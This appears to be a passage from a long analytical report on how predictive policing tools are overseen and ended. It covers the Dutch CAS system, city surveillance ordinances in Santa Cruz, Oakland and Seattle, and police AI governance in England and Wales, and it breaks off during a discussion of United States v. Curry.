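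The audit probably contributed to this change. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius wrote that after talks with the Court, the police had decided to keep certain data out of the system from the start instead of excluding them later, and that they were working toward smaller datasets. Removing the statistics made CAS easier to defend, but it may not have changed where many patrols went, because past crime had determined most of the forecasts in the pilots.

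### Out of use

In the summer of 2024 the Algorithm Register still listed CAS as "In use." On December 12, 2025, the police changed the entry to "Out of use." They wrote in the new entry that they regularly evaluated their algorithms and had decided after one such evaluation to phase out CAS from December 1. They gave no reasons and did not say what the evaluation had found.

More than two months later, on February 24, 2026, the newspaper NRC reported the system's end under a headline saying the police had silently dropped the algorithm. NL Times covered the story in English on February 27. By then Ismail El Abassi, a member of parliament for the party DENK, had submitted ten questions. On March 19 the justice minister, David van Weel, told the Tweede Kamer that he would miss the usual deadline because he did not yet have all the information. He answered on March 30, four months after the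 phaseout began.

"In silence" is only partly fair, because anyone who opened the register in mid-December could have seen that CAS had ended and in which month. The police also left the old description in place, so readers could still learn what the system had done. Residents of Plainfield or Milpitas had nothing comparable. But a register entry informs only people who think to look it up, and this one didn't explain the decision. The public got an explanation only because a newspaper noticed and a member of parliament asked.

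In his answers to the Tweede Kamer, Van Weel gave three reasons. It was unclear exactly what CAS added to police operations. The criteria the police had drawn up for it no longer met current standards, which became clear after the force began improving its oversight of algorithms about a year and a half earlier. And fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than the benefits justified.

He also said that CAS had helped several teams by giving them better information for deploying people, but he offered no figures. The two statements can both be true, since a team may find a map useful even if no one can show that it reduced crime. But the police academy had reached much the same conclusion in its 2017 evaluation, which found that officers were fairly positive but crime figures showed no benefit. The police kept using CAS for more than eight years after that evaluation.

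The third reason probably explains the timing best. The government already knew in 2022 that CAS had shortcomings, but Yeşilgöz-Zegerius treated them as problems the police could fix while still using the system. Van Weel did not say whether the shortcomings in 2025 were the same. By then, however, the police were weighing the cost of repairs against the system's benefit, which nobody had ever measured.

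The police decided to stop using CAS through their own quality review, without an order from parliament or the Court of Audit. The outside checks may still have influenced the decision, because they had raised the standard of proof the police had to meet. Van Weel wrote that the police had adjusted CAS several times over the decade, partly because of concerns others had expressed.

Journalists kept investigating whether the system worked. Follow the Money, an investigative news site, requested the underlying documents, some of which concerned a test in Amsterdam, according to Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026). The headline of Debrauwer and Davidson's article, *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* (2026), translates as "Police algorithm 'predicted' crime for years. Without proof that it worked." Van Weel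 had conceded the same point less bluntly in March, and it fits the pilot results. The lack of proof does not mean that the patrols had no effect, which would be just as hard to prove from the same records.

### What the minister did not answer

Several of Van Weel's replies avoided the question. When El Abassi asked how many people the police had checked or approached without concrete suspicion, only because they were in a high-risk area, Van Weel gave no number. He replied that a check on an individual needs its own legal basis and cannot rest on a risk score alone, and that the police had therefore always had a concrete reason before they acted.

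That answer describes the rule, but El Abassi had asked about practice. It is also hard to reconcile with the pilots, in which Mali and colleagues found that most orders only called for extra patrols at the marked places and times. Officers don't need to suspect anyone to drive through a street, but where they drive determines whom they meet. To answer the question, the police would have needed to record which checks took place during patrols based on CAS, and Van Weel mentioned no such record.

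El Abassi also asked whether it was true that CAS had lacked clear goals, measurable criteria for success and formal quality standards. Van Weel did not answer yes or no. He said, correctly, that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure, and then turned to the new standards. He did not mention the pilots, although the 2015 pilot plan had set a measurable expectation for burglary that the four teams failed to meet.

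The third indirect reply concerned neighborhoods where many residents have a migrant background. El Abassi asked how far the minister could rule out that CAS had led to more monitoring there. Van Weel said that CAS was not a monitoring system but acknowledged that its results may have led to closer supervision of some neighborhoods, which he did not name. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had been more direct in 2022, when she said that she could not rule out an indirect distinction. Van Weel said that the police had received no signs of actual discrimination, but he did not report the findings of the bias check she had requested. Without those findings, the absence of complaints is weak evidence, since few of the people stopped would have known about CAS.

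He was clearer about the future, writing that systems causing direct or indirect discrimination are not allowed. He saw no need for rules beyond the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk.

His account of the data was incomplete. He told parliament that the data came from crime reports by citizens and businesses and, until 2022, from neighborhood statistics. The Algorithm Register also lists the number of known suspects living near each square. The police usually identify suspects and record where they live, so the model used the results of police work as well as reports from the public.

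This creates another route for the feedback loop. Suppose officers patrol a marked square and arrest a man who lives two kilometers away. His address can raise the scores of the squares around his home, which could bring more patrols to his neighbors even if no crime has occurred there. The register refers to suspects, not convicted people, so his address could count even if a judge later acquitted him.

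According to the register, CAS used only anonymized information that nobody could trace to individuals. Anonymization protects the suspect's identity on the map, but his address still affects the score in the same way. Van Weel was right that the output never named a person, but some of the input was about particular people, so the distinction between forecasting places and forecasting people is less clear than his answers suggested.

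The size of this effect depends on the type of crime. Most burglary suspects come to police attention after a victim's report, so patrols may have had little extra influence. Officers find many drug-dealing suspects themselves, so the feedback loop could have been stronger for that crime. If the police have kept the records, they could test this by rerunning old maps without the suspect counts and seeing which squares no longer appear.

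## Santa Cruz, Oakland and Seattle: city councils that ban or must approve police technology

Members of the Dutch parliament could question ministers about CAS, but the police did not need parliament's consent to use it. In Los Angeles, the civilian commission ordered its review after seven years of patrols. Some American cities require an elected or civilian body to approve a technology before the police may use it. Such a rule would at least have drawn attention to PredPol in Palo Alto, where the council paid for it through an unexplained item in a package of police equipment. Whether the rule achieves more depends on which products it covers and whether anyone checks them again after the vote.

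### Santa Cruz: a ban that the council can lift

Santa Cruz, California, was one of the first cities to try software from PredPol, a local company (Route Fifty, *Santa Cruz bans predictive policing*, 2020). The police dropped the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. On June 23, 2020, the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing and facial recognition (Los Angeles Times, *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, 2020). The ordinance was due back for final adoption on August 11 (Ibarra, *Santa Cruz becomes first U.S. city to approve ban on predictive policing*, 2020).

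KQED reported that Mills fully supported the ban. The ban ended no patrols, because his officers had stopped using the forecasts three years earlier, but it kept a later chief from quietly buying the software again.

*Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the Santa Cruz city code prohibits city departments from obtaining or using predictive policing technology until the council approves it by resolution. Before approving it, the council must find that the technology "meets scientifically validated and peer reviewed research," that it "protects and safeguards the civil rights and liberties of all people," and that it "will not perpetuate bias." The press called the ordinance a ban, but it is closer to a prior approval requirement with a demanding test.

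It is unclear how a product could "meet" research. If the phrase means that published studies must support the product, the council would still have to decide what those studies must show. Supporters and opponents could both cite the Los Angeles trial, in which the algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did but did not prevent measurably more of it. No study could establish that software will never perpetuate bias, so a council that took the wording literally would never approve any product.

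A council that read the chapter loosely could approve a product in one evening. The council makes the findings itself, and the chapter does not specify who must supply the evidence or whether an independent expert must review it. After approving a product, the council does not have to review it again.

The definition covers software that people use to predict "trends about crime or criminality in the past or future," and its examples include where and how often crimes occur. Because the definition depends on how the software is used, the police would also need approval for a forecasting program that their own analyst wrote or one built into a larger product.

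However, the city might never learn of a violation, because the chapter requires no audit or annual report. If staff receive a forecast they did not ask for, they must log it and publicly disclose that they received it. Residents and others injured by a violation can ask a court to enforce the chapter, but they must first give the city written notice and ninety days to fix the problem. Few people stopped in a forecast box would know to do this.

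### Oakland: a commission, two reports and a ban

Oakland adopted its surveillance ordinance in May 2018 and amended it in January 2021. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires police who want a new surveillance technology to notify the chair of the city's Privacy Advisory Commission before they seek money or proposals for it. Police must then submit an impact report and a draft use policy. The commission reviews both at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy.

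The council may approve the technology only if it decides that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. If the commission gives no advice within ninety days, city staff may take the proposal to the council anyway.

The impact report must describe the alternatives the police considered and explain why each is inadequate. It must also summarize other cities' experience, including failures and unexpected costs. A police department that proposed PredPol under such a rule would have had to mention that Milpitas had abandoned it. But the department that wants the product also writes the report, and council members may not know what it left out.

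Once the council has approved a technology, the police must report each year how and in which police districts they used it, what it cost, and what residents complained about, along with crime statistics that help people judge whether it worked. They must also give the race of each person "subject to the technology's use," unless the commission waives this. For a risk map, that phrase could mean everyone on a marked street or only the people whom officers stopped there. Even under the narrower reading, the reports would contain figures that nobody had in Los Angeles or the Netherlands.

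The council must then reconsider whether the benefits still outweigh the costs. If it decides that they do not, the city must stop using the technology. No reviewer of PredPol or CAS had this much power, but the decision is left to the council's judgment, and no particular result obliges it to act. The ordinance contains one automatic stop, which applies to technology the city already had and is triggered by delay, regardless of results. If the commission misses its ninety-day deadline and the council then fails to approve the technology within four meetings, the city must stop using it until the council approves it.

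The reports also take work to write and read. A staff report by the City of Oakland (2017) recorded concern about the workload, and the commission responded by changing the draft ordinance and agreeing to set priorities for the first year. The agenda in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC Aug 6 Meeting Packet* (2020) included an annual report on license plate readers, an impact report on another police product, and proposals to change what annual reports contain and when they are due. The amended ordinance lets the commission extend a deadline once, by up to sixty days.

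The same agenda included a proposal to ban predictive policing. The commission backed the ban unanimously, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, in its coalition letter to the council, *Community Support for the Privacy Advisory Commission’s Proposed Amendments* (2020). The council's vote was also unanimous, according to KTVU's *Oakland 1st to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance tech*.

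Oakland's ban is stricter than Santa Cruz's. It covers both algorithms that forecast places or times with a high risk of crime and any information that comes from them, so Oakland police cannot ask a neighboring force for its forecasts. The council also did not specify any findings that would lift the ban, so it would have to amend the ordinance to allow the technology.

In another respect Oakland's ban is narrower, because it exempts algorithms "used solely to visualize, chart, or map past criminal activity," such as heat maps. The exemption protects ordinary crime analysis. But the council justified the ban by arguing that arrest data can reflect racist policing, and a heat map can use the same data. The Baltimore simulation showed that simple crime maps can produce a feedback loop too.

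A map of past crime is also hard to distinguish from a forecast. Oakland's ordinance allows an analyst to shade each cell by the number of burglaries there last month. If she gives last week's burglaries more weight and has the software pick twenty cells for tonight's patrols, she is probably breaking the ordinance, even if both maps would send officers to the same cells.

Oakland gives residents stronger legal remedies than Santa Cruz. Anyone may sue over a violation, and a person whom the city subjects to unlawful surveillance can recover at least $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. But the annual reports cover only approved technologies, so they would not show whether the police were using a banned one. No published evaluation appears to have tested whether the police in either city comply with the ban.

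### Seattle: a law about watching individuals

Seattle's first surveillance law, passed in 2013, covered only equipment. In 2016 residents learned that the police had acquired software to monitor social media, and the council replaced the law the next year. Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017) also covers software, and it defines "acquire" to include creating or developing a tool, so the police cannot avoid the law by writing their own software.

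The ordinance covers only technology designed mainly for surveillance. It defines surveillance as observing or analyzing the movements, behavior or actions of "identifiable individuals" in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties or racial equity. A risk map that ranks cells by past burglaries analyzes places, so the ordinance probably doesn't cover patrol forecasting. The Dutch system would be harder to classify because it counted known suspects who lived near each square. Logs of how long officers stayed in a box are exempt because they monitor only city employees.

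In Seattle, the executive branch decides which technologies the surveillance law covers. Staff ask whether a product's "primary purpose" is to observe or analyze identifiable individuals. Seattle IT's *Q3 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) lists a set of charting and display components that staff decided did not meet this test. The council receives a list of these decisions every quarter and may overrule any of them. It could therefore vote to bring risk maps under the law, but a member would first have to notice one among entries such as charting tools.

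Forecasts added as a feature of an approved product are harder to classify. The police need an updated impact report if an upgrade materially changes a product's "surveillance capabilities," but the ordinance defines these as abilities to collect, capture, transmit or record data. A forecast calculated from records the police already hold adds none of these abilities. A change in the product's purpose also requires council approval, and the council would have a better argument that the feature made such a change.

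| Tool or rule | Santa Cruz | Oakland | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of high-risk places | Needs council approval | Banned | Probably not covered |
| Map of past crimes | May need approval | Allowed | Probably not covered |
| Forecasting software that police build themselves | Needs council approval | Banned | Probably not covered |
| Forecast inside a larger product | Needs council approval | Banned | Unclear |
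| Review after approval | None required | Annual report and new council decision | Annual reviews |

### What reviewers found after Seattle's council had voted

Staff at Seattle's Real Time Crime Center watch live and recorded video and combine it with police databases, mainly to help officers answering 911 calls, as Barnett reported in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*. The center is not a risk map, because it does not forecast where crime will occur. But it shows what a council can miss, because it went through prior approval and several reviewers examined it in the fall of 2026.

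A 2018 amendment to the surveillance law created a working group of seven outside members to review impact reports. Most members represent communities that government agencies have historically surveilled, according to Government Technology. In July 2024 the group urged the city not to install the police cameras, but the city went ahead, and the center opened in 2025.

That September the council voted 7–2 to add cameras in three more areas and connect the city's traffic cameras, according to *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026). According to the City of Seattle's report, the working group received notice of the changes but did not have to assess them, because the law treats an expansion as an update. A council can therefore approve a small program after a full review and enlarge it later with less scrutiny.

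Even a full review may have little influence. In *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (South Seattle Emerald, 2023), security researcher Cynthia Spiess said that the city's chief technology officer had left all of the group's recommendations out of a letter to the council, and that only one councilmember had raised the omission.

Seattle's inspector general published a review of the center's first year on September 30, 2026, twelve months after the council voted to expand the center. The review found that police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider integration of private cameras" when they developed and approved the program, according to *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), an article on the activist news site Through the Static. By then, more than 1,300 cameras were connected to or registered with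 the center, a larger network than the city had previously reported, according to KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026).

Staff could also watch the cameras without entering a case number or any other reason. The inspector general found no sign that they had shared video improperly. But without recorded reasons, a reviewer cannot tell whether an employee who watched a street for an hour was monitoring a robbery or spying on an acquaintance. The inspector general asked the police to require a reason by October 16 and to adopt rules for private cameras by March 2027. The city auditor examined the center at about the same time, and together the two reports found that it was streaming traffic cameras without authorization.

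The most detailed review came from the Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school. Mayor Katie Wilson commissioned it in March 2026 and paused much of the expansion until the review was finished. It cost about $500,000, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras* (2026).

The auditors published their 77-page report on November 9, with 19 recommendations. Several of the safeguards were unwritten, including the practice of deleting most footage after five days and a commitment by the vendor, Axon, to leave new surveillance features switched off by default. The police could change either without asking the council. Written rules allow police to use the center for "serious and violent" crimes, but Barnett reports that the department interpreted this to include "misdemeanors of all kinds." FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit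 urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026) reports that the auditors also called for a fix to AI searches that left no log.

The auditors called the evidence that the center reduces or solves crime "thin." The police said officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when the center supported them, but they counted any action by an analyst as support, even checking a camera that showed nothing. Analysts may also have helped more often with cases easier to solve. The Policing Project was not asked to measure effectiveness, which the city has left to a separate University of Pennsylvania study. It also took no position on whether the center should continue or expand, according to KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026).

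The auditors' independence was open to question. Seattle's police chief, Shon Barnes, had sat on the Policing Project's advisory board until shortly after the mayor chose the group as auditor. He said that board members had no influence over its research and he had not yet attended a meeting. Axon had funded some of the group's earlier work, until the group broke with the company over a plan for Taser drones. The auditors' findings were critical, which suggests that these ties did not make them lenient. But the group prefers regulating police technology to banning it, so it was more likely to propose rules than closure.

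Katie Kinsey, the Policing Project's chief of staff, said that if the center continued, it should do so "subject to implementing these additional policy recommendations." *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Wilson announced the next day that the expansion would go ahead immediately. *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (KIRO 7, 2026) reports that the city would spend the next several months working through the recommendations. The Los Angeles police had done much the same when they kept using PredPol while rewriting the rules for it.

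The year's two main restrictions on police surveillance came from outside the council. Wilson paused the cameras, and the police switched off their license plate readers because of a new state law. Two councilmembers, Rob Saka and Bob Kettle, pressed Wilson to turn on the new cameras for the World Cup. Prior approval by a council is a weak check when most members want the technology more than the mayor does.

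### The police case against council control

Police can reasonably object that councils and their advisers lack operational knowledge. Before the 2025 vote, the Seattle Police Department told the council in a memo that many concerns in two city bodies' letters were about license plate readers, which the proposal did not expand. The council also failed to consider private cameras properly, which suggests that its members did not fully understand what they were approving. But city departments write the impact reports the council relies on, so the police share the blame for such gaps. Operational experience also does not always lead people to favor the technology, since Mills ran a police department and supported the ban in Santa Cruz.

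A second objection is that bans can prevent ordinary crime analysis. Santa Cruz's wording gives this some support, because an analyst seems to need the council's approval to project next month's burglaries in a spreadsheet. A chart of last year's burglaries is less of a problem because it counts recorded crimes and predicts nothing, although the wording oddly refers to predicting the past. Oakland avoided most of this difficulty by exempting maps of past crime.

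A ban may still make police predictions somewhat less accurate, but without evidence that forecasts prevent more crime than a good simple map, the loss is probably small. Exempting simple maps also leaves a gap in oversight, because Oakland's reporting rules apply to surveillance technology rather than to patrols. A commander there can use a heat map to send cars to the same block every night without having to tell the council how long they stayed or whom officers stopped.

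## England and Wales: local ethics committees and a national push for crime mapping

Police in England and Wales can use a risk map without an elected body's consent, whereas police in Santa Cruz need their council's consent first. Each of the 43 local forces has a chief officer, usually called the chief constable, who decides how to deploy officers and can adopt or drop forecasting software without a public vote.

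### Who can question a chief constable

In most areas the chief constable answers to an elected police and crime commissioner. The commissioner appoints the chief constable, can dismiss them, and sets the force's budget and priorities, according to the Institute for Government's *The abolition of police and crime commissioners*. Chief constables must remain operationally independent, so a commissioner can make burglary a priority or ask what a year of patrols achieved, but cannot order a patrol car to a particular street. Commissioners therefore have more influence over the budget for mapping software than over how officers use the maps.

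Two national bodies also have a role. The police inspectorate examines how well forces perform and publishes recommendations, but it cannot compel a force to follow them. The data protection regulator can order a force to stop misusing personal data, so its powers apply more to the inputs of a risk map than to the patrols. It could ask whether a force may use suspects' home addresses, as the Dutch system did, but a patrol based on burglary counts raises few questions about personal data.

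In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish commissioners and transfer their work to mayors where possible and to boards of council leaders elsewhere. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told parliament that this would happen in May 2028 if legislation passed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform Debate* (2025). The government expects to save at least £100 million and argues that commissioners never caught the public's attention. Turnout at their 2024 elections averaged 23.2 percent.

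The plan changes who questions the chief constable but leaves control of the patrols as it is. A mayor might ask better questions about some hot spots, because better lighting or housing may reduce crime there more than a police car would. A board divides responsibility among several politicians, so voters may find it harder to punish anyone for a bad program. Rowland, in *Abolishing police and crime commissioners now*, called the benefits of boards over commissioners "far from clear."

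*The King's Speech 2026*, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included a Police Reform Bill. The Institute for Government wrote that the bill would abolish police and crime commissioners, merge local forces and create a national police service. *OPCC Chief Executive update* (2026), from the Gloucestershire commissioner's office, gave a provisional timetable in which ministers would introduce the bill in July 2026 and it would become law in March 2027.

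By November, twenty-nine commissioners and two deputy mayors had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to stop the mergers, and Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, saw no prospect yet of the necessary legislation. Ministers still planned to change the voting system for commissioner elections, according to a written answer of November 4 in UK Parliament's *Mayors* (2026). The change is odd for a post with eighteen months left, unless ministers had by-elections in mind.

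On November 18 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced about 200 Local Police Commands, which would roughly follow council boundaries. Each would have a named commander "accountable to their local community and elected officials" (Home Office, *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime*, 2026), so residents would know whom to ask about the patrols on their street. The announcement does not specify which officials could demand an answer from the commander, or what they could do if the answer was poor.

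### Kent: accurate forecasts, unknown effect

Kent police started using PredPol in 2013 and ended the contract in March 2018, BBC News reported that November. The software cost about £100,000 a year, several times what the small American departments paid.

Kent Police had more reason than most forces to trust the forecasts. In tests that Mohler and colleagues ran in Kent, the algorithm was more accurate than the local analyst, and street violence fell by 6 percent during the force's own four-month trial.

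That second figure is weak evidence. If an area normally records 500 such offenses in four months, a 6 percent fall is 30 offenses, and two successive periods would differ by at least that much by chance about a third of the time.

Superintendent John Phillips said PredPol had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was harder to show that police had used the predictions to reduce crime. Few of the American officials who canceled the software had distinguished so clearly between predicting crime and reducing it.

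Kent could have tested for a benefit much earlier. Its analyst and the algorithm had already produced competing maps for the same areas, so the force could have randomly alternated which map guided patrols, as the researchers did in Los Angeles. Even that test might not have detected a small benefit, but it would have given the force better evidence than a before-and-after figure when the contract came up for renewal.

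### West Midlands: an ethics committee that advises

The West Midlands force and its commissioner set up a joint data ethics committee in 2019. Its members come from outside the police and review proposals from the force's data analytics lab. The committee publishes its minutes. It can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it, and can ask for more information first. The advice does not bind the chief constable, who makes the final decision.

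The committee's best-known refusal concerned a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife, rather than where crime would occur. West Midlands police were leading the project with Home Office money. The developers found a coding error in how they had built the training data, and the model's accuracy collapsed when they corrected it. Wired reported in August 2020 that the committee had unanimously refused a proposal to continue developing the model.

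The case shows that advice can matter even when it is not binding, because a chief constable who overrode the committee's unanimous, public refusal would have had to defend a model that its own developers had found faulty. But the committee relied on the developers to find and report the error. If the developers had missed it, outside members reading a project summary would have had little chance of finding it.

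A map is harder for such a committee to judge because much of its harm or benefit depends on what officers do after the lab has finished. The force also has a knife crime prediction model, which Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) use as an example of hot spot mapping in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. In police records, knife crime can mean either carrying a knife illegally or stabbing someone. Officers find many illegally carried knives by searching people, so a map of possession offenses partly shows where they have searched. Stabbings, by contrast, usually come to light because someone is hurt.

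A committee could therefore ask a lab to draw the map with and without possession offenses, and to explain any places that appear only when those offenses are included. It could also ask the lab to check the map against medical records. Jorgensen and colleagues note that police can identify stable hot spots of violence by combining their own data with data from hospitals and ambulance services. Committee members wouldn't need to understand the algorithm to make either request. But to learn whether officers then searched more people in the marked places, they would need figures from the patrols, months after receiving the lab's proposal.

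No statute requires a police force to have an ethics committee, so if a mayor takes over from the West Midlands commissioner, the mayor and the chief constable could keep the committee or let it lapse.

### Amnesty's count and the police reply

Other forces do not even have to explain their tools to a committee. Britain has a standard form on which public bodies describe their algorithms, but police forces do not have to use it, and only two force records had appeared by 2025, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. Amnesty International's British section had to rely largely on freedom of information requests to find out which forces were using which tools.

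The report *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, found that 32 British police forces had used place-based forecasting and 11 had used person-based forecasting. Ten had used both, so the total was 33, or almost three-quarters of all forces. The total includes any force that had used such a tool at some point, so it is a poor guide to how many still did. It also depends on how one distinguishes a forecast from a map of past crime, a distinction Oakland's council found hard to write into law.

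Amnesty mainly argued that the tools send police to areas where they already stop and search Black people at disproportionate rates, and that the resulting records are then used to justify more patrols. It presented the racial disparities in stop and search alongside the forces' use of forecasting, and called for a ban on both place-based and person-based systems.

The disparities are serious, but they also exist where police use no forecasts, so they cannot show how much the software added. Measuring that would require comparing searches on streets the software marked with searches on similar streets it did not mark. British researchers are better placed to do this than the inspector general was in Los Angeles, because forces in England and Wales record the ethnicity of the people they search and publish the approximate locations of searches. The researchers would still need the police to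 provide the old maps.

The National Police Chiefs' Council replied to Amnesty that the public would expect police to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. It called hot spot policing and visible patrols the bedrock of community policing. Research on hot spots supports the patrols, but Amnesty had objected to the systems that choose the places and the data they use. In its reply, the council offered no evidence that forecasting software chooses places better than a simple map, or that it leaves the racial pattern of searches unchanged.

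### A national map and a national AI center

The government wants to extend crime mapping to all of England and Wales. In August 2025 it announced a competition to build a real-time, interactive map showing where crime is likely to happen, with £4 million for a first stage. It wanted prototypes by April 2026 and a working system by 2030. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behavior of known offenders.

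Data on the behavior of known offenders could lead the map to mark a street partly because of who lives there, like the suspect counts in the Dutch system. Social services data could add information about people who have never been suspects. The announcement gave dates for delivering the map but no result that would lead the government to abandon it.

A national map would also make it harder to determine who answers for a patrol. At present, a chief constable who dislikes a product can cancel it, as Kent's force did. If the government supplied the map, the commander would still choose where to send officers but would have less say over the data and the formula. A commissioner or mayor would have no local contract to refuse to fund.

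The other national project is PoliceAI, a center for developing, testing and spreading AI tools, which the government launched on June 10, 2026. It has £75 million over three years, according to the government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026). Its first-year priorities are mostly about investigations. Up to ten forces are to try software that sorts and summarizes digital evidence, and the center is to supply tools for detecting deepfakes and help return stolen property. None of these priorities concerns where officers patrol, and the announcement does not mention the crime map.

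PoliceAI promises two kinds of review that could cover forecasting software. The first is a public registry of the AI tools that police use, built with a research center at Sheffield Hallam University, with a first version due by the autumn. If the registry were complete, researchers would not have to file information requests, as Amnesty did, to learn which tools police use. A registry can still omit the reasons for ending a program, as the Dutch register did when it recorded the end of CAS.

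The second is independent testing of AI models for accuracy and bias. This may provide most of what a court or police force needs to know about software that translates witness statements. But testing a risk map's software doesn't cover how police deploy patrols with it, so Kent could not have answered its question about crime this way. A bias test on the software also wouldn't detect any difference in how officers treat people once they arrive.

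The center's ties to the police and its purpose make its independence harder to establish. It grew out of the police chiefs' own AI program, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), and the College of Policing, the profession's standards body, hosts it. Its job is both to test AI tools and to speed up their adoption. In January, Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) said the center would take the use of AI "further and faster" and make approved tools available to all 43 forces. That purpose gives the center a reason to be lenient in approving tools, even if outside testers run the tests.

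The inspectorate could provide an outside check, but its new chief has ties to PoliceAI. Sir Andy Marsh was chief executive of the College when it became PoliceAI's host, and he welcomed the center in the launch announcement. By November, Shaw was describing him as the newly appointed chief inspector of constabulary. Marsh will certainly understand police technology and may well be a tough inspector of it, but some of the tools his staff examine will come from a center he helped to establish.

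On November 25, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, which will examine whether new tools are "delivering the intended benefits," according to its *New inquiry* (2026). The committee can question ministers and police chiefs in public, but it cannot order a force to stop using a map.

### What a mixed group would accept

The people who live on the marked streets have had little part in these plans. Jorgensen and colleagues held a one-day workshop, which they reported on in August 2026, to try to show how police could involve residents before choosing a tool. They brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. About half of the 30 participants belonged to ethnic minorities. They recruited mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national program to reduce racial disparities in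 policing.

The participants worked in six mixed groups, which the organizers reshuffled at lunchtime, and considered 13 possible uses of AI. An information sheet for each use gave an example, the intended benefits and the known risks. Participants rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable and wrote down their reasons. A medium rating meant that police should use the tool only in a specific context and with rigorous checks. Not every group discussed or rated every use. The table shows the results for five of the uses.

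| Proposed use | Groups rating it medium risk | Groups rating it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spot mapping | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 4 |

The first and last rows show the most interesting contrast. Participants objected in principle to scoring people by their risk of reoffending. They thought planning where to send officers was legitimate, and objected only to how police carry out hot spot mapping.

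Participants objected mainly to using arrest data as the chief input, because arrests are a poor measure of harm, victimization or how safe residents feel, and to treating enforcement as the goal. They clearly agreed that making more arrests is not a worthy aim in itself, and they wanted police to use the maps with other agencies and connect them to the social causes of crime. They also worried that patrols would push crime elsewhere, although hot spot studies have found little evidence of this.

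Participants may have taken some of these views from the information sheet. They read there that such systems usually use arrests as input, which was not true of PredPol, the sheet's own general example. They also read a warning about feedback loops before they began, so their mention of them is not independent evidence of public concern. The sheet defined the use broadly enough to include systems that recommend stops and searches. A group that accepted a map for planning patrols might have rated a tool that recommends searches quite differently, and a single rating would not show the difference.

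Across all the uses, groups repeatedly asked whether a tool worked, whether it would bring a real benefit and whether everyone would share in that benefit. They wanted a measurable definition of success and asked "what evidence is needed to say that it's effective?" The worksheet had spaces for checks before deployment and monitoring afterward, but no space for the result that should make police withdraw the tool. The paper does not report such a result for hot spot mapping.

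Three medium ratings from a group recruited this way do not measure public opinion, and Jorgensen and colleagues do not claim they do. They note that their participants were willing to work with the police on reform, while some of the communities that policing has harmed most regard such engagement as a mistake. An organization like the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition would probably have refused the invitation. The researchers also warn against applying the ratings to other countries, particularly those where officers routinely carry guns, and say that any police force, vendor or policymaker who cited the workshop as support for adopting a technology would be misusing it.

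## What the law requires: a Virginia search and the EU AI Act

The information sheet at the British workshop grouped maps that guide patrols with systems that recommend searches, but the two raise separate legal questions. An American court examines what one officer did to one person, usually long after the shift. The European Union's AI Act regulates the software, regardless of what happens on a particular shift. Neither directly addresses the commander's choice of where to send the officer.

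### Thirty-five seconds in Creighton Court

The best-known American ruling in which judges argued about predictive policing is *United States v. Curry* (2020), from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. At about 9 p.m. on September 8, 2017, four Richmond officers were patrolling Creighton Court, a public housing community, when they heard five or six gunshots. The police department had assigned their unit there because six shootings and two homicides had occurred in the area in three months, the latest eleven days earlier. The officers drove toward the sound and reached a poorly lit field behind an apartment complex about thirty-five seconds later.

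Five to eight men were walking through the field, separately and calmly, away from where the officers thought the shots were fired. One seemed to be favoring an arm. Dispatchers confirmed the gunfire but had no description of a suspect. The officers fanned out and stopped some of the men, but not the people standing closer to the apartments. Officer Gaines ordered Billy Curry, who was holding a phone and had made no suspicious movement, to show his hands. Curry raised them, pointed toward the source of the shots and said he was looking for his nephew. Gaines told him to lift his shirt, could not see his whole waistband, and called a colleague to help pat him down. After a struggle, the officers found a silver revolver on the ground, and prosecutors charged Curry with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon.

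Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts the officer can state that point to that person's involvement in a crime. The officer may then pat the person down if he also reasonably believes that the person is armed and dangerous. Judges consider only what the officer knew when the stop began. Curry's stop began when he halted and raised his hands, so neither the half-lifted shirt nor the revolver could make it lawful.

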